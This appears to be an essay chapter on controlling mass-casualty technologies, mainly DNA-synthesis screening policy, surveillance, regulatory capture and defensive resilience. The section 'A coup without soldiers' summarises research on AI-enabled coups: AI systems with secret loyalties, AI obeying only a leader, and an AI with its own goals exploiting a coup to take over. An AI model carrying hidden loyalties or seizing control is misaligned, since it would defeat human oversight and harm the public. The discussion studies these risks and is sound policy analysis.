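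Funders can hold researchers to their promises. Most academic biologists cannot work for five years without grants, so a funding ban is a serious threat to them. But it has no effect on a company with its own capital, or on a laboratory in a country whose government wants the research. If American rules push an experiment abroad, the results may still be published by someone else.

Editors have lost much of their power to enforce restraint. A physicist whom Breit's committee turned down had few other ways to reach readers, but a biologist can now post a paper online in minutes. Bostrom makes the same point about anonymous publication on the internet.

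None of this would restrain the apocalyptic residual, who would refuse to sign a moratorium or sign it and ignore it. An agreement among researchers protects people from them only by preventing a recipe from being developed or published until somebody breaks the agreement or discovers the recipe independently. If the 5 per cent in the earlier example were each laboratory's chance of publishing in a given year, 20 laboratories would keep the secret for about a year and a half on average. At 0.26 per cent each, they would keep it for about 20 years. Even the longer delay is useful only if governments use it to develop vaccines, detectors or some other form of control.

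### How much of this exists

As of December 2026, the most developed form of this option is the American funding ban, which is only starting to operate. Agencies' detailed rules were due in mid-November, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. An earlier suspension of federally funded work that the ban might cover remains in force until the new system is ready.

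Scientific journals have had voluntary procedures for screening hazardous papers since 2003, but no committee like Breit's reviews such papers for all of them. Scientists agree most widely on not creating mirror life, but no binding international rule forbids it. In AI, a few developers leave data on dangerous viruses out of their training data, but any other developer is free to include it.

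## Screening DNA orders: the four options in one supply chain

Nobody can take back a dangerous genetic sequence once it is public, but a sequence is only text until someone turns it into DNA. Most laboratories order long pieces of DNA from a company, which builds the molecule from the sequence they send and posts it to them. In 2006 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which later reviewed the bird flu papers, recommended concentrating on the step where a sequence is made into DNA, as Mehta and Hopkins recount in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026).

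All four options now exist at this step in some form. Suppliers keep records that investigators can consult, which is a kind of transparency. Governments are starting to set binding rules, a step towards centralised regulation. A few companies handle the most complex orders, which gives them some of the power of an oligopoly. Much of the industry follows a voluntary code, the kind of coordination researchers have tried.

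### Why the supplier is a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a material, machine or service that almost every user needs and few suppliers provide. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, published in June 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that made-to-order DNA is one. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic depends on synthetic DNA or its chemical relative RNA, and a few companies and countries dominate the supply of complex genes.

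Only two laboratories may hold the smallpox virus, but its genetic sequence is public, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out. Inspecting the two laboratories is therefore not enough, and DNA suppliers also have to refuse to make the virus's genes for people with no good reason to want them.

The concern predates the AI models that now help novices with biology. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and private groups developed the first screening software a few years later. Other researchers then reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, and in 2006 a company sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly checking the buyer.

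Screening DNA orders does not stop an attacker who starts with a natural or stolen microbe, as the FBI believed the sender of the anthrax letters had done. For this reason, Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA screening, has started a second programme on contract laboratories, live pathogens and other supplies (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

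### What happens to an order

When a university biologist orders a gene, the company's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The company also checks that the customer exists, works where they claim to, and has a plausible use for the product.

If the software finds a worrying match, someone with biological training reviews the order. Many flagged orders are legitimate, since harmless microbes share genes with dangerous relatives and vaccine developers need genes from dangerous viruses. The reviewer looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use, and the company then makes the DNA, delays the order or refuses it. It may also alert the authorities, and it should keep a record in every case.

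The software can find what a sequence resembles but not why somebody wants it, so the reviewer has to judge intent, as the staff who read flagged chatbot conversations do. The DNA reviewer has an easier job because the customer has given a name and address, and the company can ask for evidence of a legitimate project. False alarms also do less harm, usually causing a few emails and a late parcel, whereas one about a chatbot user can send the police to an innocent person's home. Suppliers can therefore tolerate far more false alarms per plotter than a system like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon could.

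If an attack occurred, investigators could use records of DNA orders to look for everyone who had bought related material, which might shorten a search like the seven-year one for the sender of the anthrax letters. Records might also deter people who fear prison, but not the apocalyptic residual, the people who would attack even at great cost to themselves.

### The honour system

Several leading DNA suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009. Its members share a protocol for screening sequences, handling doubtful orders and keeping records, so that a customer refused by one member should not be able to buy the same DNA from another. The protocol is voluntary, as was the guidance the US government issued in 2010.

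In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls the screening of DNA orders largely an honour system. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away a paying customer, whom a less careful competitor may then serve. He expects that someone will eventually put the money first. This is the unilateralist's curse with a profit motive added, and many companies could give in to it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, of which only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify.

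Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Zakaria and colleagues think many suppliers in poorer countries have no duty to screen because their governments have not yet considered the subject, rather than because anyone opposes it. If so, those countries may be easier to persuade than the holdouts in nuclear diplomacy.

Tests have found that some companies don't screen DNA orders and that the software used by those that do has gaps, although screening firms released fixes for one software flaw before researchers published it in October 2025, according to IFP and Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

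IFP thinks screening would meaningfully reduce the risk once about 80 per cent of suppliers did it, provided attackers could not identify the rest. Monrad and colleagues, who helped write that strategy, have set two targets for 2030. More than 80 per cent of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

If 80 per cent of suppliers screened orders and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous one, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72 per cent of the time. That would be far too little protection against a weapon that anyone with the DNA could make, since more than 2,000 of the 8,000 attempts in the earlier example would still succeed. But if only 30,000 specialists could use the technology, the same screening would lower the chance of a successful attack from about 3 per cent to under 1 per cent.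 Screening is therefore most valuable while making a pathogen still takes rare skills. The estimate for specialists probably overstates the benefit somewhat, since they are also the people most likely to have another source of material.

Neither calculation includes the value of a warning. Reporting a refused order to the police could end a plot, so an attacker who did not know which suppliers screened would take a serious risk with each order.

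### Washington's new standard

The first federal rule with any force was the 2024 *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It worked through research funding, as the ban on dangerous gain-of-function work later did. Federal agencies were to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the planned timetable, under which suppliers would screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) from 26 April 2025 and at least 50 from 13 October 2026.

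On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first of those dates, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took 18 months, and the industry could not be sure which rules would apply in the meantime. The promised guidance had still not appeared on 2 October 2026, when Ram (2026) warned readers of the legal news service Law360 that suppliers would soon have to flag sequences based on what they do, as well as on whether they resemble something on a government list.

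The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, explains its main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop synthesis machines only from "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

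The main change is that NIST will check compliance, whereas the 2024 framework relied on companies' own statements. NIST will also set the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences, and test screeners and suppliers by posing as an attacker. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a warning will not depend only on the company that stands to lose the sale. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, adds that the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers. Publishing it will help honest buyers, but it will also make it harder to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers screen.

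A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also ties compliance to the law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have good reason to control what their staff buy.

The policy binds only recipients of federal funding. Agencies are meant to carry it out in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but it has no mechanism for this, so a private company or individual without federal funding may still buy from anyone. Because it is an executive document, a later president can rewrite it, and NIST's duties under it depend on available funding. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and until its deadlines arrive, American screening will still depend largely on the voluntary code.

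### The bills and the open letter

A statute could cover the rest of the market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines for making them, to people in the United States, regardless of federal funding. The Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill on 29 January, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee.

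Those companies would have to screen sequences and verify who their customers are. They would also report suspicious orders to a shared system designed to protect customers' privacy, so that officials or an independent body could spot patterns across suppliers. Auditors would test companies at random intervals, and a company that failed would have a grace period to fix the problems. A court could stop a violation and award up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company.

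The bill also tries to limit the burden. Universities and other institutions with a good record could get faster reviews, clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks, and the Commerce Department would have to revisit its rules at least every two years. The bill would also exempt customer information from freedom of information requests, which would protect trade secrets but make it harder for outsiders to find out whether officials were misusing the data.

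The definition of a supplier would cover foreign companies with American customers but not American companies that sell only to customers abroad. NTI wants Congress to cover sales to foreign customers too, and to combine the Senate bill with H.R. 10197, a House bill. According to ChinaTalk, a House bill by Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan, apparently the same one, is narrower than the Senate's.

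In early June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI division signed an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Nobel laureates, national security experts from both parties and leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped to organise the letter. The text, which GEN published as *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, asks for one national standard rather than a patchwork of state laws. Legislators in California and New York had already introduced their own bills.

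The DNA manufacturers' signatures carry more weight than the AI companies', because the manufacturers would have to do the work the rule requires. The letter asked Congress to act in its current session, which ends in early January 2027. Neither bill had become law by early December, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets will have to be reintroduced.

### Outside the United States

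Mehta and Hopkins surveyed other governments' positions in October 2026. The European Commission proposed a biotechnology law in December 2025 that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue above $15 million, that maximum would exceed the $750,000 in the American bill.

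| Place | Instrument | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Issued; full force in October 2027 |
| United States | S. 3741 | All suppliers to American customers | Bill |
| European Union | Biotechnology law | All suppliers in the EU | Proposal; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody | Published; voluntary |
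| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, including private ones | Stalled over its rules on genetic modification |
| China | None at national level | Nobody | Some large companies follow the IGSC code |

China matters most among the places without a rule because it has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count. Its largest companies, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the IGSC and say they screen orders. The smaller ones are a greater worry because they are harder to assess. ChinaTalk proposes that the United States and China discuss screening in their AI talks, arguing that it is narrow, is fairly easy to verify and threatens neither country's main interests. Mehta and Hopkins see mistrust between the two countries as an obstacle because it discourages officials from sharing information about suspicious customers.

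Mehta and Hopkins are more hopeful about trade. American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and a foreign supplier that wants their business would have to meet American rules. The two estimate that American law could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide this way. But a small company with no American customers would have no reason to comply, and an attacker could seek one out. The overall risk could therefore fall by much less than half, even if the rules covered half of all orders. The Biological Weapons Convention would not help, because it has no inspectors.

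### Machines on the laboratory bench

An attacker might also avoid suppliers by using a desktop machine, which lets a laboratory make its own DNA without showing the sequence to anyone outside. Partly for this reason, Bostrom suggested that a small number of closely monitored providers offer DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a machine. He listed this among targeted measures that would give partial protection against some dangerous technologies, alongside background checks for staff in certain laboratories and licences for amateur biologists.

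As in any oligopoly, having few providers reduces the chance that one of them will make a disastrous mistake. If each of 700 suppliers had a 1 per cent chance of filling a disastrous order in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 99.9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the five holders in the earlier example. These figures are only illustrative, because real suppliers differ a great deal and their mistakes are not independent.

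To reach five, however, governments would have to close or take over most of an industry spread over many countries, and end sales of machines that honest laboratories find convenient. Researchers would probably pay more and wait longer, and the remaining companies could learn a lot about everyone's work. Such a change would also conflict with another of IFP's aims, keeping genetic material cheap and easy for legitimate users to get.

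The new American policy is less drastic. Machines that federally funded laboratories buy must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST checks. The laboratories keep their machines, but these work rather like a monitored service. S. 3741 would apply its screening rules to every company that makes or resells such machines and has American customers, whoever the buyer is.

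Little of this work is under way. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody working full-time on securing desktop machines, although they consider it necessary. They also concede that screening may prove less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would put their money elsewhere.

### Who pays, and who profits

The oldest objection is cost. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR (republished by KPBS, 2019) that the price of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed. Software does most of the screening, but a highly paid employee has to review ambiguous matches. Suppose one order in 100 needs an hour of review at $100 an hour. That adds $1 to the average order, which hardly matters for a $500 gene but is a tenth of the price of a $10 strand. Lowering the screening threshold from 200 nucleotides to 50 means screening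 many more cheap orders.

Gronvall proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, so that screening would become a market advantage. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly argues that a universal rule would mostly require what responsible companies already do, and that companies that refused would lose the world's largest market. This argument works well for large suppliers but less well for a new company with few staff, which would have to build a compliance system before it had much revenue.

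Critics worry that the rules could entrench the dominant companies. The large suppliers' support for regulation should prompt some suspicion, since DuPont also came to support limits on CFCs when they would bind its rivals. Mehta and Hopkins accept that big companies can absorb the cost more easily and stand to benefit. Consolidation would also bring the industry closer to the few providers Bostrom proposed, but without the close monitoring that was the point of having so few.

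Firms that sell screening could gain even more. Under the new policy, approved suppliers will have to send their orders through a verified screener, which guarantees these firms a market and lets them see their customers' designs. Nearly all the screening firms are American. Mehta and Hopkins want tax incentives and export finance to help the sector grow. In response to the worry about capture, they argue that more competition among screeners, under standards that NIST publishes, would spare small suppliers the expense of building their own systems. The standards seem to protect against capture better than the subsidies do, because a subsidised industry would have its own reasons to lobby for more complicated rules.

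An open-source screening tool, which Tessa Alexanian helped build before joining Sentinel Bio, offers another protection. If NIST verified a free tool, no supplier would have to buy a commercial one, and a paid screener that raised its prices too far would lose customers. Somebody would still have to pay biologists to keep the free tool up to date and review its matches.

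## Tyranny and capture, and whether defence could replace control

Screening DNA orders gives nobody much power over other people, but stronger controls would, and they could go wrong in three ways. A ruler could use the system against the public, the controlled industry could shape the rules in its own favour, or the few people who hold the technology could use it to seize the state.

State surveillance is the option most open to abuse by a bad ruler, because software that can identify plotters can also identify dissidents. Industry has most to gain from bending centralised regulation, because it has to win over only one office. The risk of a seizure of power comes mainly from oligopoly. Agreements among researchers are the least dangerous of the four options, because they give nobody authority over the others, although a leading laboratory could cite safety to keep its data from rivals.

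### A system on standby

Bostrom openly acknowledges the dangers of surveillance and world government, but in only one paragraph. He writes that better social control could protect despots from rebellion. It could also let a ruling ideology or an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life, because people with unpopular beliefs could no longer hide in anonymity. Even without persecution, people who thought everything they said was on the record might become guarded and conventional.

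A world government captured by a pernicious ideology or a special interest might never allow an experiment that showed a better way to govern. At present people can compare governments and sometimes leave a bad one, but nobody could leave a world state. About three million East Germans went to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and many of those who stayed watched West German television.

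Bostrom points out that his argument supports only a narrow power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. But any cameras a state installed to detect those acts would record other acts too.

He wants the surveillance system early because a reliable one would take many years to build, while a laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody could use it to kill on a mass scale. States could therefore build the whole system in advance and use very little of it until an emergency came.

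One objection is that a later ruler would only have to switch the system on. Bostrom himself calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", and he quotes the privacy analyst Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but Sanchez thought the cameras would "prove too potent a tool of control" if the wrong people ever took over.

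Bostrom has two answers besides the technical safeguards of structured transparency. A careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic. Even if the project made tyranny more likely, the protection might be worth that risk. The point about panic has some merit, since the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of September 2001.

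But the risk from a standby system accumulates. Suppose a country chooses a government every four years, and each has a 1 per cent chance of using the system against its opponents. The chance that at least one does so over a century is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22 per cent. If each government has a 5 per cent chance, the chance over a century is 72 per cent. Even one such government could use the system to stay in power.

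The standby proposal also assumes that governments would leave the system unused until it was needed. The system would have to cover every country to protect against a contagious pathogen, and the V-Dem Institute in Sweden estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024. Many of those people's governments would use the system from the start.

Something similar has happened with much simpler technology. Before the Second World War, Dutch towns kept careful population registers that recorded each resident's religion, for ordinary administrative reasons. The German occupiers used them to find Jews, and about three quarters of the country's Jews were murdered, a far higher share than in France or Belgium. Historians usually count the registers among several reasons for the difference. In 1943 members of the resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry because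 they thought its records were dangerous.

Max Borders, in The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, objects that there is no way to regulate the regulators, and that states have committed the largest mass killings. He is right on the second point. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, or roughly two million a year. Other scholars think this is too high, but even a much lower figure would far exceed the roughly 3,000 people killed in September 2001 in the deadliest attack by a non-state group.

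The record does not settle the matter, because a mass-casualty technology would change what individuals can do. A yearly chance of one in 500 of an attack that killed a billion people would also mean two million expected deaths a year. The comparison therefore depends on how likely such a weapon is and how much a surveillance system would add to state killing, and nobody has good numbers for either. Borders proposes reducing the number of people willing to use violence, but Bostrom calculates that halving the number of would-be attackers would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk of devastation.

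### How industry bends the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes this tendency to the industry's greater resources and greater interest in the outcome. Suppose a rule earns five companies $60 million each per year and costs 300 million people a dollar each. The companies have a strong reason to lobby for the rule, but few people will write to a legislator over a dollar.

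The public is in an even weaker position against companies when a technology could cause mass casualties. If companies persuaded a regulator to loosen a rule, and the change raised the yearly chance of an attack that killed a million people by one in 1,000, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. In most years nobody would die, and the companies could point to a clean record.

Capture can also make rules stricter. An established company may welcome a licence that its small competitors cannot afford, as DuPont welcomed limits on CFCs. Stricter rules of this kind raise prices and shut people out, but they do not obviously make an attack more likely, so for preventing mass killing, rules that are too loose are worse than rules that are too strict.

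AI has the features that *Law Proofing the Future* associates with capture: fast innovation, companies that know far more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about capture in AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry would bring about weak rules or none, and 15 of them said it could do so through agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues policymakers consider. These informed opinions about what could happen do not show how often it does.

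The most careful measurement so far gives less cause for alarm that companies are burying officials in technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. A small cluster of organisations made over half of all citations by commenters to their own work.

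Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone allow capture. But companies that can contact officials directly have less need to cite research, and earlier studies of American rulemaking in general found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. The evidence may also favour industry before anyone cites it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how entangled companies are with academic AI research, and argues that calls for more evidence often serve as a pretext for delay. Delay is especially dangerous if the missing evidence is a successful attack.

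Political spending is easier to trace. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups before the November elections. The largest group, Leading the Future, wanted a single national approach to AI and lighter regulation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), its advertisements would discuss the economy and immigration and might not mention AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that an allied group spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had backed AI regulation and who lost his race.

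The money did not necessarily cause that one defeat, and the industry was divided. A rival group that favours more oversight had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* in late October that the AI groups were changing tactics after a backlash in both parties against their spending. Companies have meanwhile turned to lobbying, which rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026 according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

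There is good evidence that AI companies are trying to shape the rules, but much less that they have succeeded. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a harsher view, describing the industry's influence as a threat to the rule of law and governments as complicit in it. But companies can also use accusations of capture to defeat regulations they dislike, as *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes. A useful check is whether a rule would still stop a dangerous customer if the biggest company had written it.

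### A coup without soldiers

A seizure of power has always needed many people. In August 1991, as Bostrom notes, the leaders of the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by replacing the people whose cooperation a plotter needs. They describe three routes. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that institutions such as the army then adopt. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

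The formula for a leaked secret shows why the number of people in a plot matters. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or telling somebody. The chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. If AI cuts the number to five, the chance rises to 77 per cent. This is a problem for oligopoly, because the small number of holders that keeps a weapon from leaking would also help to keep a conspiracy secret.

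Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, that outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest capabilities. Wider access would weaken the oligopoly, but only slightly if it extends to a court, a legislature and a few regulators rather than to the public. The checks depend on finding deliberately hidden loyalties, which nobody can yet do reliably.

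A reader of *AI-enabled coups* also worried that attempting such a coup would make it much easier for an AI with its own goals to take over. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the coup, and could not easily use people to check what it was doing.

*AGI and World Government* (2026), from Forethought, the research organisation that published the coup study, describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a world government without anyone having chosen one. The project could pull far ahead through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI quickly builds much better AI. The people in charge would decide whom the AGI obeyed, and if their lead grew large enough, they could disarm rivals and stop others from catching up. Forethought presents this as one possibility among several and makes its recommendations tentatively.

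Those recommendations favour a project run by a coalition of democracies over one run by a company or a single country, because the other governments could resist if one turned authoritarian. Forethought does not insist on including everyone, since going from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion is a gain of about one. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the value of representation grows with the logarithm of the number of people represented, and the billions left out would have good reason to dispute that.

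The project's rules would also be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after some years. Forethought cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a precedent. Its members signed interim agreements in 1964, when the United States held a share of about 61 per cent, and permanent ones in 1971 that reduced American control. But the other members had some leverage, because they could threaten to build their own satellites. The partners in an AI project with an overwhelming lead might have no such threat to make when the rules came up for renegotiation.

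A weak state is dangerous too. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that liberty survives in a narrow corridor between a "despotic Leviathan", a state that AI makes too strong to resist, and an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its authority to private groups with powerful AI. Measures that guard against one tend to push a society towards the other.

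### Do people need weapons to stay free?

An exchange on LessWrong takes the two sides of this corridor to their extremes. The first post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, argues that a monopoly is necessary and would probably be tolerable.

The argument that control is necessary starts from weapons that are cheap and practically impossible to defend against. Mutual deterrence can restrain two owners of such a weapon, but it breaks down as the number of owners grows. The only remaining option is to keep the weapon from spreading, which takes an authority stronger than everyone else. In the post, the American and Chinese governments take over the leading AI projects and together stop anybody else from building dangerous systems. Ordinary people could still use AI after the authority had removed the dangerous parts.

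The argument that such rule could be tolerable rests on abundance. If advanced AI made goods and labour very cheap, even a few willing rulers could give everyone a good life at a tiny cost to themselves. Less generous rulers could not easily push those few aside, because each would hold weapons terrible enough to deter an attack. The post compares this with the way the United States leaves North Korea alone despite being far stronger.

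A reader replied that people also have an urge to dominate others, and that in many it is stronger than altruism. The reader argued that the masses gained political power when firearms let a peasant shoot a knight. Their economic value had never protected them, just as it does not protect slaves in a diamond mine. The reader concluded that ordinary people keep power only while they can threaten the strong, so cheap weapons that favour the attacker are a good thing. The reply also argues that the North Korean example supports this view, because the regime can protect itself with a nuclear threat but its citizens have no way to threaten the regime.

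The argument for a tolerable monopoly fails because having a few generous rulers might not make the public safe. Suppose there are ten rulers, each with a 20 per cent chance of caring enough about strangers to protect them and a 20 per cent chance of wanting to dominate people. The chance that at least one would protect strangers is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, and the chance that at least one would want to dominate people is the same. The generous ruler would have to risk mutual destruction to stop the cruel one, and nuclear states have not run that risk for the people of North Korea.

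Advocates of armed citizens are right that freedoms granted by the powerful are not rights, because the powerful can withdraw them. Their claim that only a threat to kill gives people power is much less convincing. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53 per cent of the non-violent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Protesters may choose violence when their chances are already poor, which would explain part of the gap, but the result is still hard to reconcile with that claim. Strikes and soldiers' refusal to shoot seem to give people a great deal of power.

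Mass-casualty weapons are also very different from rifles. One person with a rifle has little power over a government, so an armed revolt needs thousands of supporters, and its strength depends roughly on how many people agree with it. A pathogen would let one person with no supporters pose the same threat. Members of the apocalyptic residual would not use that threat to bargain. A released disease would also kill the attacker's neighbours at least as readily as it would kill a ruler with a private stock of vaccine.

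So the conclusion in favour of cheap weapons should be rejected, but the worry behind it remains. If AI systems replaced workers and soldiers, strikes and refusals would lose their force. The most useful protection would be to reserve some tasks, such as ordering an arrest or firing on a crowd, for people who can refuse.

### Making attacks fail

The LessWrong post rests on the premise that defence is hopeless. If that is wrong, societies might need much less control of any kind.

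Bostrom's term "differential technological development" means speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. His examples include outbreak monitoring, public health capacity and better air filters. He thinks such measures would work in only some scenarios, and perhaps only temporarily.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave defence a much larger role in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He called his position "d/acc", in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin fears both catastrophe and the concentration of power that people might accept to avoid it. He wants inventors to focus on tools that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as cleaner indoor air, vaccines and secure software. He also argues that freedom does better where defence is easy,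 citing mountainous Switzerland as an example. In a 2025 follow-up he nevertheless suggested one control as a last resort, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two.

The mathematics of contagious disease favours defence. If each infected person infects R others, an outbreak dies out once measures block more than 1 − 1/R of transmission. That is 67 per cent for R = 3 and 90 per cent for R = 10. If air filters, masks and rapid testing each cut transmission by 40 per cent and work independently, together they leave 22 per cent of it (0.6³), low enough to stop any disease with an R below about 4.6. By contrast, a control that had to prevent the release itself could miss no more than one attempt in 800,000.

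Early warning also helps. If cases double every four days, an outbreak detected 20 days sooner will have 1/32 as many cases when it is found.

This is the best argument for defence, but it has limits. People infected before the measures started would still die, and compliance fades. Agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax, have no chain of transmission to break. Filters and masks also have to be in place beforehand, because even the Covid vaccines, which were developed in record time, were first authorised in Britain and the United States about 11 months after the virus's sequence was published.

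In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover, rather than "nonproliferation", which limits who can obtain powerful AI through export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. They think such limits would need ever harsher enforcement as training became cheaper. They also think limits would create single points of failure, because many applications would depend on a few models with the same flaws. Attackers could exploit those flaws widely, as computer worms once spread through the many machines that ran Windows.

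They group resilience policies into four kinds. Three would help however AI develops: protecting democratic institutions, building expertise and transparency, and preparing defences such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth includes open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one. They recommend it only cautiously, because it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

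They argue that whatever works against existing bioterrorism will also work against bioterrorism with AI. The same kinds of defence would work, but they would need to be more effective. If AI multiplied the number of capable attackers by ten, a screening system would have to miss only a tenth as large a share of them as before to keep the danger the same.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan ask how much time restrictions on AI would gain. Open models are at most months behind closed ones, so Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should use those months to strengthen defences. For biology, their proposals include better screening of DNA orders and tracking access to dangerous materials, which are also controls. Their disagreement with Bostrom is therefore about whether governments should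 restrict the makers of general tools or the suppliers of dangerous materials. Given the evidence about open models, the case for restricting the suppliers is stronger.

They acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, money and many agencies working together, while an order to a few AI companies needs only a signature.

The most detailed official-looking plan also mixes defence with control. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, treats biological threats as spreading well beyond state programmes. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was President Biden's homeland security adviser. The plan covers prevention, detection, attribution, response and recovery. Its prevention measures concern AI models, biological data, DNA screening and laboratory rules, so the controls come first and the defences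 deal with whatever gets through.

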